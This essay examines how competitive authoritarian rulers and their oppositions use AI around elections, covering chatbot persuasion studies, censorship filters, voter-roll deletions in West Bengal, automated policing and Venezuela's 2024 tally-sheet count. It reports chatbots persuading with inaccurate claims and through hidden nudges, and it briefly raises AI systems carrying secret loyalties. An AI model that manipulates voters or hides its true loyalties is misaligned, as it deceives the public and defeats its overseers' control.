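A competitive authoritarian government can flood social media with posts more easily than it can delete critical ones, because flooding doesn't require control of the platforms. AI removes most of the cost of writing, filming and translating, as Fidesz's videos showed in Hungary. The posts can help a ruler without persuading anyone, because thousands of invented supporters can make him look more popular than he is, and people who think their neighbours are content are less likely to join a campaign. Opposition politicians who spend a day denying a false story also have less time to talk about prices.

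Most political content has small effects on votes, though. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point. Mass advertising would have to work much better than ordinary advertising to keep an unpopular government in power.

### Shaping what chatbots answer

A Chinese national standard requires chatbot companies to drop any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable", according to Ryan and colleagues. Companies must also test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The results are uneven. In April 2025 a driver rammed a crowd outside a primary school in Zhejiang province. Most chatbots had no information about it, according to Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, but a model called Kimi-K2 gave a detailed answer based on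 WeChat articles that had since disappeared.

Other governments may influence foreign chatbots without giving any orders, because models learn from the text available in each language and can reproduce the views of state media where they produce much of that text. In an audit of 6,051 prompts across 37 countries, reported by Fortune (2026), several American models described countries with less press freedom more favourably when prompted in the main local language than in English. A report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, also found that American models sometimes behaved as though an authoritarian country's political restrictions applied to users elsewhere.

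A competitive authoritarian ruler who already dominates the media could benefit without voters noticing, because AI models learn from what those media publish. But he can't decide what a foreign model will answer about last week's scandal. Models also learn from opposition newspapers, and a voter can ask again in English or try another chatbot.

### How far a conversation can move a voter

Researchers know more about persuasion by chatbots than about other uses of AI in propaganda, because they can assign people to conversations at random. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their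 agreement again.

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points toward the side the model argued for, compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. A month after talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, people had kept between 36% and 42% of the change.

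Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a percentage point, so a government with files on every citizen would gain little from using them to write arguments, though they might help it choose whom to approach. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims. In the most persuasive setups, nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

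A ruler wouldn't need the most advanced model either. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model generate several possible replies, and trained a second model to predict which would persuade best and choose that one. This made the small model about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

Language models are now also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with champion debaters who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the models by 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching with the model that had beaten them did not close the gap. But when the researchers limited the model to human speed and message length, the coached debaters matched it, which suggests that the model's main advantage is how much information it can supply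 in a few minutes. A party with a thousand good canvassers could lose its advantage over a rival with a chatbot, at least among voters willing to chat.

About two months before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day.

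| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Extra share intending to vote for that candidate, compared with people whose chatbot supported the rival |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
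| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

Each gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots. The pro-Harris chatbot alone added about two points to her support, and the pro-Carney chatbot added about five to his. The American effects are the smallest, perhaps because most voters had made up their minds about Trump years earlier. If so, AI attacks on a little-known challenger would work better than AI praise for a ruler voters have known for a decade. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre chatbot added 7.2 points to his support, but only 2.5 when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence. Chatbots promoting a government with few achievements to cite may be less persuasive for the same reason.

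The chatbots were less effective at influencing turnout. In the United States, they made their own candidate's supporters rate themselves about 2.5 points more likely to vote on a 100-point scale, but their attempts to discourage the rival's supporters from voting had no detectable effect. In Canada, neither side's supporters became significantly more likely to vote, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's did. These results give little evidence that a ruler could use chatbots to persuade opposition voters to stay home.

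Voting takes more effort than stating an intention, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation with an AI could get people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with 14,779 British adults, it raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, while opinions changed mainly among those who did not.

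A ruling party might therefore gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to vote than by trying to convert opponents. Many ruling parties can already do this with membership lists, local officials and offers of jobs, which limits what a chatbot can add.

### Voters who don't want to talk about politics

According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers paid participants in these experiments, and Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A voter at home can close the chat, watch football or listen to the other side.

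*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in conversations where the political topic had to come up naturally. The researchers built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly switched some participants to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

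The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, the hidden arguments would have added about one vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21. The estimate for the hidden arguments is imprecise enough that their true effect could be zero or nearly four votes in 100.

After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive version had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added suggested questions and economic news to the service, which raised the share to 60%. Dividing the average effect by that share gives about 0.06 standard deviations per person reached, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so passing remarks had little effect even on people who saw them.

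Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade users openly to have much effect, and that doing so would make it easier to regulate and more likely to lose customers. In a competitive authoritarian regime, the ruler may control the regulator, but users could still leave. The experiment tested the effect of arguments but not of omissions. A chatbot can leave out a minister's corruption without waiting for a natural opening in the conversation, and its users may never learn that something is missing.

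The votes a ruling party gains from a chatbot depend on how many people talk with it. Suppose the chatbot wins over five of every 100 voters who talk with it, as the pro-Carney chatbot did, and a third of them remain persuaded on election day. The party would gain roughly 0.2 percentage points if one voter in ten talked with the chatbot, and roughly 0.8 if half did. Gains of that size could decide a very close election but would not have saved Lungu in Zambia or Orbán in Hungary.

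A ruler can get people's attention in ways that a researcher can't. He could put the chatbot in the app people use to claim benefits, or require public employees to talk with it, though some might resent this enough to vote against him.

These experiments took place in democracies, and none tested a ruling party's own propaganda or counted real votes. If a government introduced a persuasive app in some districts before others, researchers could compare how the districts voted. They would need to know why some districts got it first, because a government would probably start where it was most worried about losing.

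### How fear spoils the censor's data

Censorship software learns from what people write, so it gets worse when fear keeps them quiet. This is Yang's "digital dictator's dilemma".

Suppose people have 100 ways of criticizing the government and fear drives 80 of them out of public view. A filter trained on public posts learns to recognise only the other 20. In calm times it seems nearly perfect, because people use only those 20. In a crisis, people lose their caution and use all 100, and if each is equally common, the filter could miss four fifths of the criticism. Training it on millions more posts from calm times wouldn't help, since they contain the same 20.

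Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. According to Crooked Timber, he scored them with a Chinese social media company's own model for judging how politically sensitive a post is. The model became less accurate as censorship and repression increased, and even less accurate in times of crisis, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution. Adding more censored data barely improved it. Adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, outside the reach of Chinese censors, made it significantly more accurate.

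Yang concludes that the free world helps autocrats censor. Yang adds in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, that censored text can also affect AI systems built in democracies. Law thinks foreign posts are only a partial help to censors, since people in China use coded expressions that Chinese speakers abroad don't need. He advises Chinese speakers on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't learn codes from their posts.

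Language models probably weaken Yang's argument. They are trained on large amounts of uncensored text, the kind of data that helped in his experiment, and they can often interpret unfamiliar phrases. Some protests, such as the blank sheets of paper in 2022, would still be hard for them to recognise.

A newer study, *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China* (Cao, Li and Yue 2025), compared a censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company with human censors, and tested how it coped with attempts to evade its keywords. The system still fell notably short of the human censors. Cao, Li and Yue think its main strength is profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Such a system may therefore be more useful to a ruler for identifying his critics than for silencing them.

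A censorship filter in a competitive authoritarian regime has more open criticism to train on than one in China. But new slogans, candidates and scandals appear within weeks during an election campaign, so the filter may be least reliable just before the vote.

### Polls and simulated voters

Crooked Timber notes that authoritarian governments have long run secret opinion polls and petition systems because they want to know what people think without making it public. AI could make polling much cheaper. A program that telephones people, asks about prices and schools and follows up on their answers could interview far more people than a polling firm's staff. But it would not make people less afraid to answer honestly, since someone who doesn't trust a human interviewer has little reason to trust a government machine that records the call.

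Simulated voters, often called synthetic respondents, avoid that difficulty because the pollster doesn't question real people. A language model answers as if it were, for example, a 50-year-old farmer in the north, and the pollster repeats this for thousands of invented people. But the model's answers are based on what people have written. The 37-country audit found that models described a country more favourably in its own language when its press was less free, so the simulated answers may repeat the ruler's own propaganda to him.

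A government can correct some of the simulation's errors by checking it against past elections, if it knows the honest count. That works less well when opinion has shifted since the last vote, which is when the ruler most needs a warning. Combining simulated answers with real complaints, sales figures and a few trusted interviews would probably work better than using any of these alone.

### What a ruler does when he sees defeat coming

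A ruler who learns early enough that he is losing can drop an unpopular policy or replace a hated minister. With only a few months left, he is more likely to spend on pensions and gifts. He can also ban his rivals or cancel the vote. Or he may refuse to believe the warning, as Fidesz did.

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. Suppose that out of 100 elections, 90 are safe, with a 2% chance that the ruler loses, and 10 are dangerous, with an 80% chance. He loses 9.8% of them on average, the rate that Samet found. If he can't tell which elections are dangerous, he faces the same 9.8% risk before each one. Suppose also that 30% of rulers who try to ban the opposition lose power in the attempt. Given what he knows, holding the election is then always safer than trying to ban the opposition.

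An accurate forecast changes that, because attempting closure with a 30% risk of losing power looks better than holding an election with an 80% risk. If heavy spending would cut the election risk to 40%, a ruler with loyal courts and police would still choose closure. But if independent judges or a divided army raised the risk of closure to 60%, he would spend on the election instead.

| Per 100 elections due | Defeats at the polls | Rulers who fall while trying to close the regime | Regimes that close |
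|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate warning, strong control of courts and police | 1.8 | 3 | 7 |
| Accurate warning, weak control of courts and police | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |

With a warning, rulers with strong control lose office about half as often as before, and seven competitive authoritarian regimes become closed autocracies. Rulers with weak control also lose office less often, but their regimes keep holding elections that the opposition can win. Better forecasts would therefore threaten competitive elections most in countries where the ruler already controls the courts and police, as Hun Sen did in Cambodia.

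Closure also makes the ruler's next forecast worse, because he no longer has a competitive vote to learn from.

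## Whether automation frees rulers from officials and police who can refuse

A ruler who learns that he is about to lose an election still needs other people to change the result. Village mayors have to bring in votes, clerks have to keep the electoral roll and add up the votes, judges have to confirm the winner, and the police have to face the crowds who object. In a close election, he may lose power if any of these groups refuses.

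In the Philippines in February 1986, about thirty computer operators walked out of the national counting centre because the totals on the public board did not match their own figures. President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory anyway, but part of the army turned against him and he fled later that month. In Malawi, the official results of the May 2019 election put President Peter Mutharika about three percentage points ahead, but the Constitutional Court annulled them, partly because officials had changed tally sheets with correction fluid. Soldiers had protected opposition marchers during months of protest, and Mutharika lost the new election by a wide margin.

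Most refusals attract less attention than these, or than a Hungarian police captain's televised interview. A mayor takes the party's money but brings in few voters, or a clerk pretends to have lost an order until the election is over.

### Finding the disloyal official

Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. But states are collecting more data on their own staff, and AI tools can merge records once kept in separate systems. Nagawa thinks that illiberal leaders can now identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal, and that the laws protecting civil servants need updating.

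Suppose a minister wants to know who gave a journalist a copy of a contract. Ministry computer logs show that 40 people opened the file, telephone records show that three of them called the newspaper, and expense claims show that only one of those three was in the capital that week. Investigators could always do this by hand for one leak. Software that reads all the records could do it for every leak, and could also look for officials who handle some orders much more slowly than others. False alarms matter less in a leak investigation than in a search of the whole population, because the investigation starts with only 40 people.

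*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) describes how China's Zero Trust program compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. A ruler could use such a program to control officials, because where many of them take bribes, he can prosecute the ones he distrusts and leave the rest alone. But the rollback suggests that a weaker ruler who relies on local bosses for votes may struggle to impose one on them.

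### Seeing is not enforcing

Lian's "last-mile problem" is that someone still has to act on what the ruler learns. Lian writes that "seeing is not enforcing", because a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Nagawa's argument weakens this objection, since police officers are state employees too, with phones, bank accounts and personnel files. Software that can find a disloyal clerk might also find a policeman who lets protesters go. But the threat of punishment deters an officer only if he expects the ruler to stay in power long enough to punish him.

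A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that expectation matters. After a disputed election, an officer is ordered to beat protesters. If he refuses, his superiors find out with probability *p*. If they find out and the ruler survives, they punish him, which lowers his payoff by 10. If he obeys and the ruler falls, the new government gives him an equal punishment. Obeying also lowers his payoff by 1 through bad conscience, whether or not the ruler survives.

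If he thinks the ruler will survive with probability *s*, his expected loss is 10*ps* when he refuses and 10(1 − *s*) + 1 when he obeys. He obeys if *s* is greater than 11/(10 + 10*p*).

| Chance that superiors notice a refusal (*p*) | The officer obeys if he rates the ruler's chance of survival above |
|---|---|
| 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 100% | 55% |

Better monitoring keeps an officer obeying even when the ruler is much more likely to lose power. But even if his superiors notice every refusal, he stops obeying once he thinks the ruler's chances of staying in power are not much better than even. Many officers can reach that point together when an opposition proves that it has won an election, as in Serbia in 2000.

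Monitoring should therefore help a ruler most in the quiet months before a vote, when an official who stalls on orders expects to have the same boss next year, and least on the night of a defeat. The calculation leaves out that monitoring could also help him that night if he had already used it to dismiss officers who looked unreliable, though a purge would remove experienced people and might frighten loyal ones.

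### Striking voters from the rolls

India provides the best-documented case of automated checks on voters, although scholars disagree about whether it is still a democracy. In 2025 its national Election Commission began a "Special Intensive Revision" of the rolls to remove dead and duplicate voters and record migration. In the state of West Bengal, voters had to link themselves or a relative to the 2002 roll. Software then searched these links for what the commission called "logical discrepancies".

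According to The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, the software flagged a voter if more than six people had named the same ancestor, or if a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older. It also flagged voters whose grandparents were less than 40 years older, or whose records had mismatched names or genders. The commission had digitised the old rolls in haste, and a senior official did not know whether the result was 95% accurate or 60%. Alt News reported that the software routinely mishandled spelling variants such as "Mohammed" and "Muhammad".

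*India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness* (Mohan, 2026) reports that the revision of the voter register removed 9.1 million names in West Bengal before the April 2026 state election. Officials examined about six million cases individually, in a process called adjudication.

| Stage in West Bengal | Voters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in mid-December 2025 | 13.1 million (17% of voters) | The Reporters’ Collective |
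| Still flagged on 2 January 2026 | 9.5 million | The Reporters’ Collective |
| Sent to adjudication | About 6 million | Mohan |
| Found eligible | 3.2 million | Mohan |
| Removed after adjudication | 2.7 million | Mohan |

More than half of the voters in adjudication were eligible. The commission did not explain how the number of flags had fallen by 3.6 million in the preceding weeks.

Some of the 2.7 million removals were also mistakes, but nobody knows how many. Chatterjee reports in *West Bengal SIR* that by 7 August appeal tribunals had decided 82,782 cases, and that 91% of them ended with the voter on the roll. People with good documents are probably more likely to appeal, so that rate may not hold for everyone removed. It may also include voters who stayed on the roll after someone else challenged their inclusion. Of the 3.83 million appeals, 1.61 million challenge a voter's inclusion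 and 2.22 million seek to restore a name, according to Hindustan Times' *Deleted voters’ appeals to get priority, Supreme Court tells Bengal SIR tribunals* (2026).

The corrections came too late for the election because the commission had closed the roll on 11 April. Hindustan Times' *In Bengal, voters await their fate* (2026) reports that the tribunals had decided 126,194 appeals by 21 September. At the pace of the previous six weeks, the restoration cases alone would take more than six years.

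Mohan calls the software AI-based, and the Supreme Court criticised it as opaque. But its known rules are simple comparisons that ordinary software can make. If the commission used AI, it probably did so to turn scanned pages into text.

Trinamool Congress, which then governed West Bengal, accused the commission of helping its main rival there, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), but partisan intent has not been shown. The Sabar Institute, a research organisation in Kolkata, found that almost 62% of the deleted voters were women. In some constituencies, most deletions under the discrepancy rules were of Muslims. Both groups had leaned toward Trinamool in surveys of earlier elections.

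Such rules can also disadvantage some groups without anyone planning it, because families with early marriages or names with several spellings break them more often. The Wire found that flags for very young parents were more common in districts where most people belong to officially recognised tribal groups. The commission's explanation is that fake voters had linked themselves to genuine voters' families to stay on the roll, according to Nagaland Tribune's *Bengal SIR* (2026). But the commission seems to have kept using the software after the Supreme Court said in February that the software's standards ignored realities in India. In October the court had still not decided whether the discrepancy category was legal, according to Jain's *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement* (2026).

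Removals after adjudication averaged about 9,200 in each of the state's 294 seats. If all of those removed were genuine voters, if 80% would have voted, and if 70% of those would have chosen Trinamool and the rest the BJP, Trinamool would have lost a net 2,900 votes in an average seat, enough to change only close contests. The commission denies that the removals cost Trinamool 31 seats, noting that the party won 21 seats by margins smaller than the number of people removed, according to Jain's *Wrong To Say SIR Adjudicated Deletions Led To Trinamool Loss* (2026).

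The revision also affected officials' ability to refuse. By law, local registration officers decide whose eligibility to question, but The Reporters' Collective found that they printed notices from the commission's software and signed them in bulk because the deadlines left no time to consider each case. SabrangIndia's *West Bengal* reports that an association of state officers warned that its members would be blamed for exclusions they had no part in. Hindustan Times' *SIR* (2026) reports that two of the three national election commissioners objected to decisions at least 14 times.

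None of this stopped the revision. The officers kept their legal power to refuse but had no time to use it. People still mattered at the next stage, where adjudicators found 3.2 million voters eligible.

### Counting votes that outsiders can't check

Changing a paper count takes many accomplices. To gain 100,000 votes, a ruler might add 100 at each of 1,000 polling stations with the help of five officials at each, and any of those 5,000 people might talk. If voters use machines that keep no paper record, a few programmers could add the same votes and leave observers nothing to recount. Ordinary software is enough, and a ruler who controls the electoral commission already has access to the machines.

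Kenya's 2017 election dispute was about the electronic transmission of results. The Supreme Court ordered the electoral commission to open its servers to inspection, but the commission did not fully comply. Partly for that reason, the judges annulled President Uhuru Kenyatta's victory, though they found no misconduct by Kenyatta. He won the repeat election, which his main opponent boycotted. The system was ordinary software, and the claim that someone had used it to rig the vote remained an allegation.

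The evidence of deliberate manipulation is stronger in Venezuela. In 2017 Smartmatic, the company that supplied its voting machines, said the authorities had overstated turnout in a national vote by at least a million. In the 2024 presidential election, opposition volunteers collected the machines' printed results from more than 80% of polling stations, which showed Nicolás Maduro losing by more than two to one. The electoral council declared him the winner anyway, the supreme court backed him, and the police arrested about 2,000 people. The fraud was plain from the printouts, but Maduro stayed in office because judges, police and soldiers went along with it.

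Paper slips that each voter can check make software fraud much easier to catch. If someone has altered 1,000 of a country's 10,000 machines, and officials compare the slips with the electronic totals on 50 machines chosen at random, the chance that they miss every altered machine is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If they check only 20 machines, it is about 12%. The check works only if someone outside the ruler's control chooses the machines and judges act on the results.

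### Rewarding supporters and inspecting opponents

Venezuela also shows how a government can use benefits to influence voters. In 2017 it began issuing a "fatherland card" that people used to get subsidised food, and the Chinese company ZTE helped build the card's database. During the 2018 presidential election, the ruling party put up stalls near polling stations where voters could scan their cards, and Maduro spoke of a prize for those who did. The purpose was openly partisan, and the technology was just a database and a scanner. The stalls could record who had turned out but not how they had voted.

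An older Venezuelan list also relied on ordinary software. In 2004 supporters of President Hugo Chávez circulated a searchable file of people who had signed petitions for a vote to remove him. The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel and their colleagues found that signers' earnings then fell by about 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

In West Bengal, the link between voting and benefits is so far only alleged. In November 2026 the Supreme Court asked the state government to answer claims that people deleted from the voter rolls were losing food rations and welfare, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran.

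AI could help rulers more with inspecting firms than with distributing benefits, because inspections need skilled staff. If a tax office can audit only 1% of firms, and those include half of the opposition's donors, journalists can see the pattern. If AI lets the office audit every firm, the government can claim to treat them all alike while still choosing which violations to prosecute. There seems to be no documented case of this yet. A prosecutor would still have to bring each case, and a judge would have to rule on it.

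AI could also help a ruling party find mayors who took its money and delivered few votes. But mayors are useful because they know whose son needs a job and which voters are wavering. They can also make threats in conversation, whereas a program that stops a pension leaves a record that a lawyer can show a court.

### Replacing officials, police and soldiers

A ruler who can't trust his officials may try to replace them with AI. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that this could end a choice all autocrats face between capable subordinates, who can turn on them, and loyal but mediocre ones. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither statement is evidence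 that AI can do the officials' work.

To control an election without officials' cooperation, a ruler would have to automate several kinds of work. Paperwork is the easiest to automate, as the notices in West Bengal showed. Bullock and colleagues consider automating officials' discretionary decisions one of the main ways very capable AI could shift power toward the state. Vote counting is already partly automatic. Software can draft a court ruling, but a judge must sign it for it to have legal force.

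Force is the hardest to automate, because machines would have to hold a street or take someone into custody. Semi-autonomous police robots are at an early stage of development, according to Lawfare. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, writes that the Chinese Communist Party wants AI to run its surveillance state through drones, vehicles and humanoid robots, with little human participation. The present system is corrupt, costly and labor-intensive. If China still depends on people, competitive authoritarian governments with less money will probably depend on them for longer.

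A ruler would not need to replace everyone, however. Suppose he has 20,000 riot police and needs 8,000 of them to control the capital. He fails if more than 12,000 refuse. If drones and robots cut the number he needs to 2,000, he can lose 18,000 and still control the capital. He could choose those 2,000 for loyalty and pay them well. Lawfare similarly argues that automated policing reduces the number of officers a commander has to win over. Amodei's claim that AI would remove the limit on repression could therefore come partly true long before machines do all the work of soldiers.

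Gunitsky objects that a ruler who automates his state comes to depend on the few engineers who run its systems. They could delay an alert or make a recognition system fail when a rival moves against him, and he could not judge their work. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and also removed them. Russia seems to recognise the danger of losing such people, since it exempted IT workers from mobilization in 2022 and subsidised their mortgages. Forethought adds that an AI system might have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so a ruler could not be sure whom it would obey.

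Gunitsky also gives a recent example of the risk Pan raised of losing access to foreign models. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company shut off both models for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Engineers are still easier to manage than an army. A ruler can watch 50 of them more closely than 50,000 soldiers, and have several teams check one another. AI that maintains other AI would reduce the number of engineers further, and Gunitsky mentions a prominent researcher who expects such systems to become fully autonomous soon. But Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even AI with general human abilities does not promise a bureaucracy without people.

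### Why the people stay

A ruler who wants other governments to recognise his elections has reason to keep people in visible jobs even if machines can do the work. A victory confirmed by a judge is harder to dispute than one confirmed only by a computer, and drones attacking voters would look worse abroad than a line of police.

Officials can also take the blame for automated decisions. Registration officers in West Bengal feared this because software had produced notices in their names. But an official whose signature the ruler needs can still withhold it, and a refusal by one well-known judge may embarrass the government more than refusals by many clerks.

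If machines could reliably replace soldiers and police, rulers would have less need to keep up democratic appearances. Levitsky and Way argue that many of these rulers hold competitive elections only because they are too weak to abolish them. If such a ruler no longer feared that his forces would refuse orders, he could stay in power much longer, but he could also stop holding elections he might lose.

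## What oppositions gain from the same tools

An opposition trying to win an unfair election has to reach voters without the government's broadcasters, find support outside the big cities, expose official corruption and prove how people voted. AI can help with each of these tasks, though the Venezuelan opposition hardly needed it to produce unusually complete proof of its election victory in 2024.

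### How Venezuelans proved the count

María Corina Machado won the opposition's primary in October 2023 with more than 90% of the vote. The authorities barred her from the presidential election and blocked her first replacement, so Edmundo González, a former diplomat, ran instead. Broadcasters heavily favoured President Nicolás Maduro, and many refused to run opposition advertisements. But the Carter Center, an American group that monitors elections, found in *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) that voters still had a clear choice on 28 July 2024.

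Venezuela's voting machines print two paper records. Each voter gets a printed slip to check and put in a box. After the polls close, the machine prints a tally sheet with each candidate's total and a QR code that a phone can read. Polling staff then count the slips in about half of the boxes by hand. Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, explains that this system makes secret rigging hard, because an altered machine would print either wrong slips or a tally sheet that doesn't match them.

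Venezuelan law let each candidate place a witness at each of about 30,000 voting machines and gave each witness a copy of the tally sheet. Infighting and disorganization had kept the opposition from collecting enough sheets in earlier elections. This time it had 90,000 party representatives, according to ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets*. Officials kept some out of the polling stations, but others stayed until after 11 p.m. to get their sheets.

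Witnesses scanned the QR codes with a custom-made app that immediately gave campaign workers the totals. Other volunteers carried the paper sheets by motorcycle, car, bicycle and boat to places where they could scan them. Index on Censorship describes secret centres with a laptop, a scanner and a portable generator, from which activists took the originals to another hiding place. The opposition put the scans on a website where voters could enter their identity number and see the sheet from their voting machine.

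Shortly after midnight, the electoral council declared Maduro the winner without publishing results for any polling station. By 1 August the opposition had published tally sheets from 81.7% of stations.

| Basis of the result | González | Maduro |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral council's announcement of 2 August | 43.1% | 51.9% |
| Published tally sheets | 67.1% | 30.4% |
| Published sheets, plus a vote for Maduro from every registered voter at the missing stations | 50.2% | 47.8% |

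The Carter Center calculated the last row to test whether the missing sheets could have given Maduro the win. They could not, because those stations had 3.58 million registered voters and González led by 3.92 million. The Center also checked 100 randomly chosen stations and found no difference between the opposition's figures and the opposition's photographs of the sheets. *Caracas Chronicles' More Evidence Backs the Election Results Published by the Venezuelan Opposition (2024)* describes election-night videos that matched the published sheets, apart from small discrepancies that were often due to human error.

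The electoral council blamed a cyberattack for its failure to publish detailed results and cancelled three audits that could have tested the claim. The supreme court then confirmed Maduro's victory after a review that no opposition observer could attend.

The QR codes left little for AI to do because, as Kronick notes, they spared the opposition from typing in figures or relying on error-prone text-recognition software. AI would help more in a country where polling staff fill in result sheets by hand. If two volunteers each spent five minutes typing in every one of 30,000 such sheets, the work would take 5,000 hours, or a ten-hour day for 500 people. A model that reads photographs could do most of it overnight if the pictures were clear. According to PBS News, the Associated Press could not read 4% of the Venezuelan images. The opposition would also still need someone in each polling station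 to bring out the paper sheet.

### Why proof did not remove Maduro

Security forces and armed pro-government groups put down protests by thousands of Venezuelans. Human Rights Watch's *Punished for Seeking Change* (2025) reports credible accounts of 25 killings and more than 2,000 detentions. Provea (2026), a Venezuelan human rights group, lists five detained protesters who had served as witnesses or coordinators at polling stations. Maduro urged people to report protesters through VenApp, an app designed for complaints about public services. Global Voices' *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression* (2024) describes Venezuelans abroad lobbying Google to remove an app they linked to the detentions.

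In Serbia in 2000, a parallel count helped persuade members of Milošević's elite to desert him. Brian Fonseca, who studies Latin American armed forces, told WLRN (2024) a week after Venezuela's vote that he saw no cracks in the military. Human Rights Watch attributes the military's loyalty to a system that rewards abusive officers and punishes those who support democracy. An officer who had seen the tally sheets knew Maduro had lost but had little reason to think other officers would act on it.

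The army's loyalty also explains why Maduro had kept voting machines that could disprove his claims of victory, since he could use an honest count when he won and ignore it when he lost. Corrales and Kronick (2025) argue in *How Maduro Stole Venezuela's Vote* that his predecessor, Hugo Chávez, installed the system when he was popular and wanted to defend real victories against false charges of fraud.

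American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. In October she promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but set no date (Martinez 2026, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*). Maduro's removal was neither a turnover nor a democratization, because voters and protesters did not bring it about and his former deputy still governs.

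### Ways round captured media

Venezuelan journalists used AI more than the people who collected the tally sheets did. After the election, the authorities detained nine journalists and charged four with terrorism. Independent outlets responded with a newscast presented by two AI-generated characters, so that no reporter had to show their face. Real journalists wrote the four-minute programmes, and about 20 news sites posted them on social media (Rueda, NPR, 2024). *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (Caracas Chronicles, 2024) reports that pro-government campaigns had used AI presenters to spread false news a year earlier.

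In Pakistan, the opposition used AI to let a jailed leader campaign. Former prime minister Imran Khan had been in prison since August 2023 and could not run in the February 2024 election. Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* describes how his party, the PTI, made a four-minute speech for an online rally in December 2023. Khan sent notes through his lawyers, party staff expanded them in his style, and an ElevenLabs tool read the text in an imitation of his voice. A party official told Dawn that the match was only 60% to 65%, but that it made people believe Khan had given the speech.

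Imran Khan's allies had to run as independents in Pakistan's 2024 election. They won more seats than any party, and Khan claimed victory in a speech that used an AI clone of his voice. Nover, writing for GZERO Media, notes that his rival Nawaz Sharif also claimed victory. Parties opposed to Khan then formed a government under Sharif's brother. AI let Khan reach voters from prison, but nobody can tell how many votes his speeches won, since he was already one of the most famous people in the country and many voters were angry about his imprisonment.

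The same software could help a candidate reach the provinces by reading one speech in several languages, but it can't replace people voters know. In Venezuela the opposition organized small neighbourhood groups, and the Miami Herald describes how they divided the work among witnesses, lookouts and people who carried the tally sheets away.

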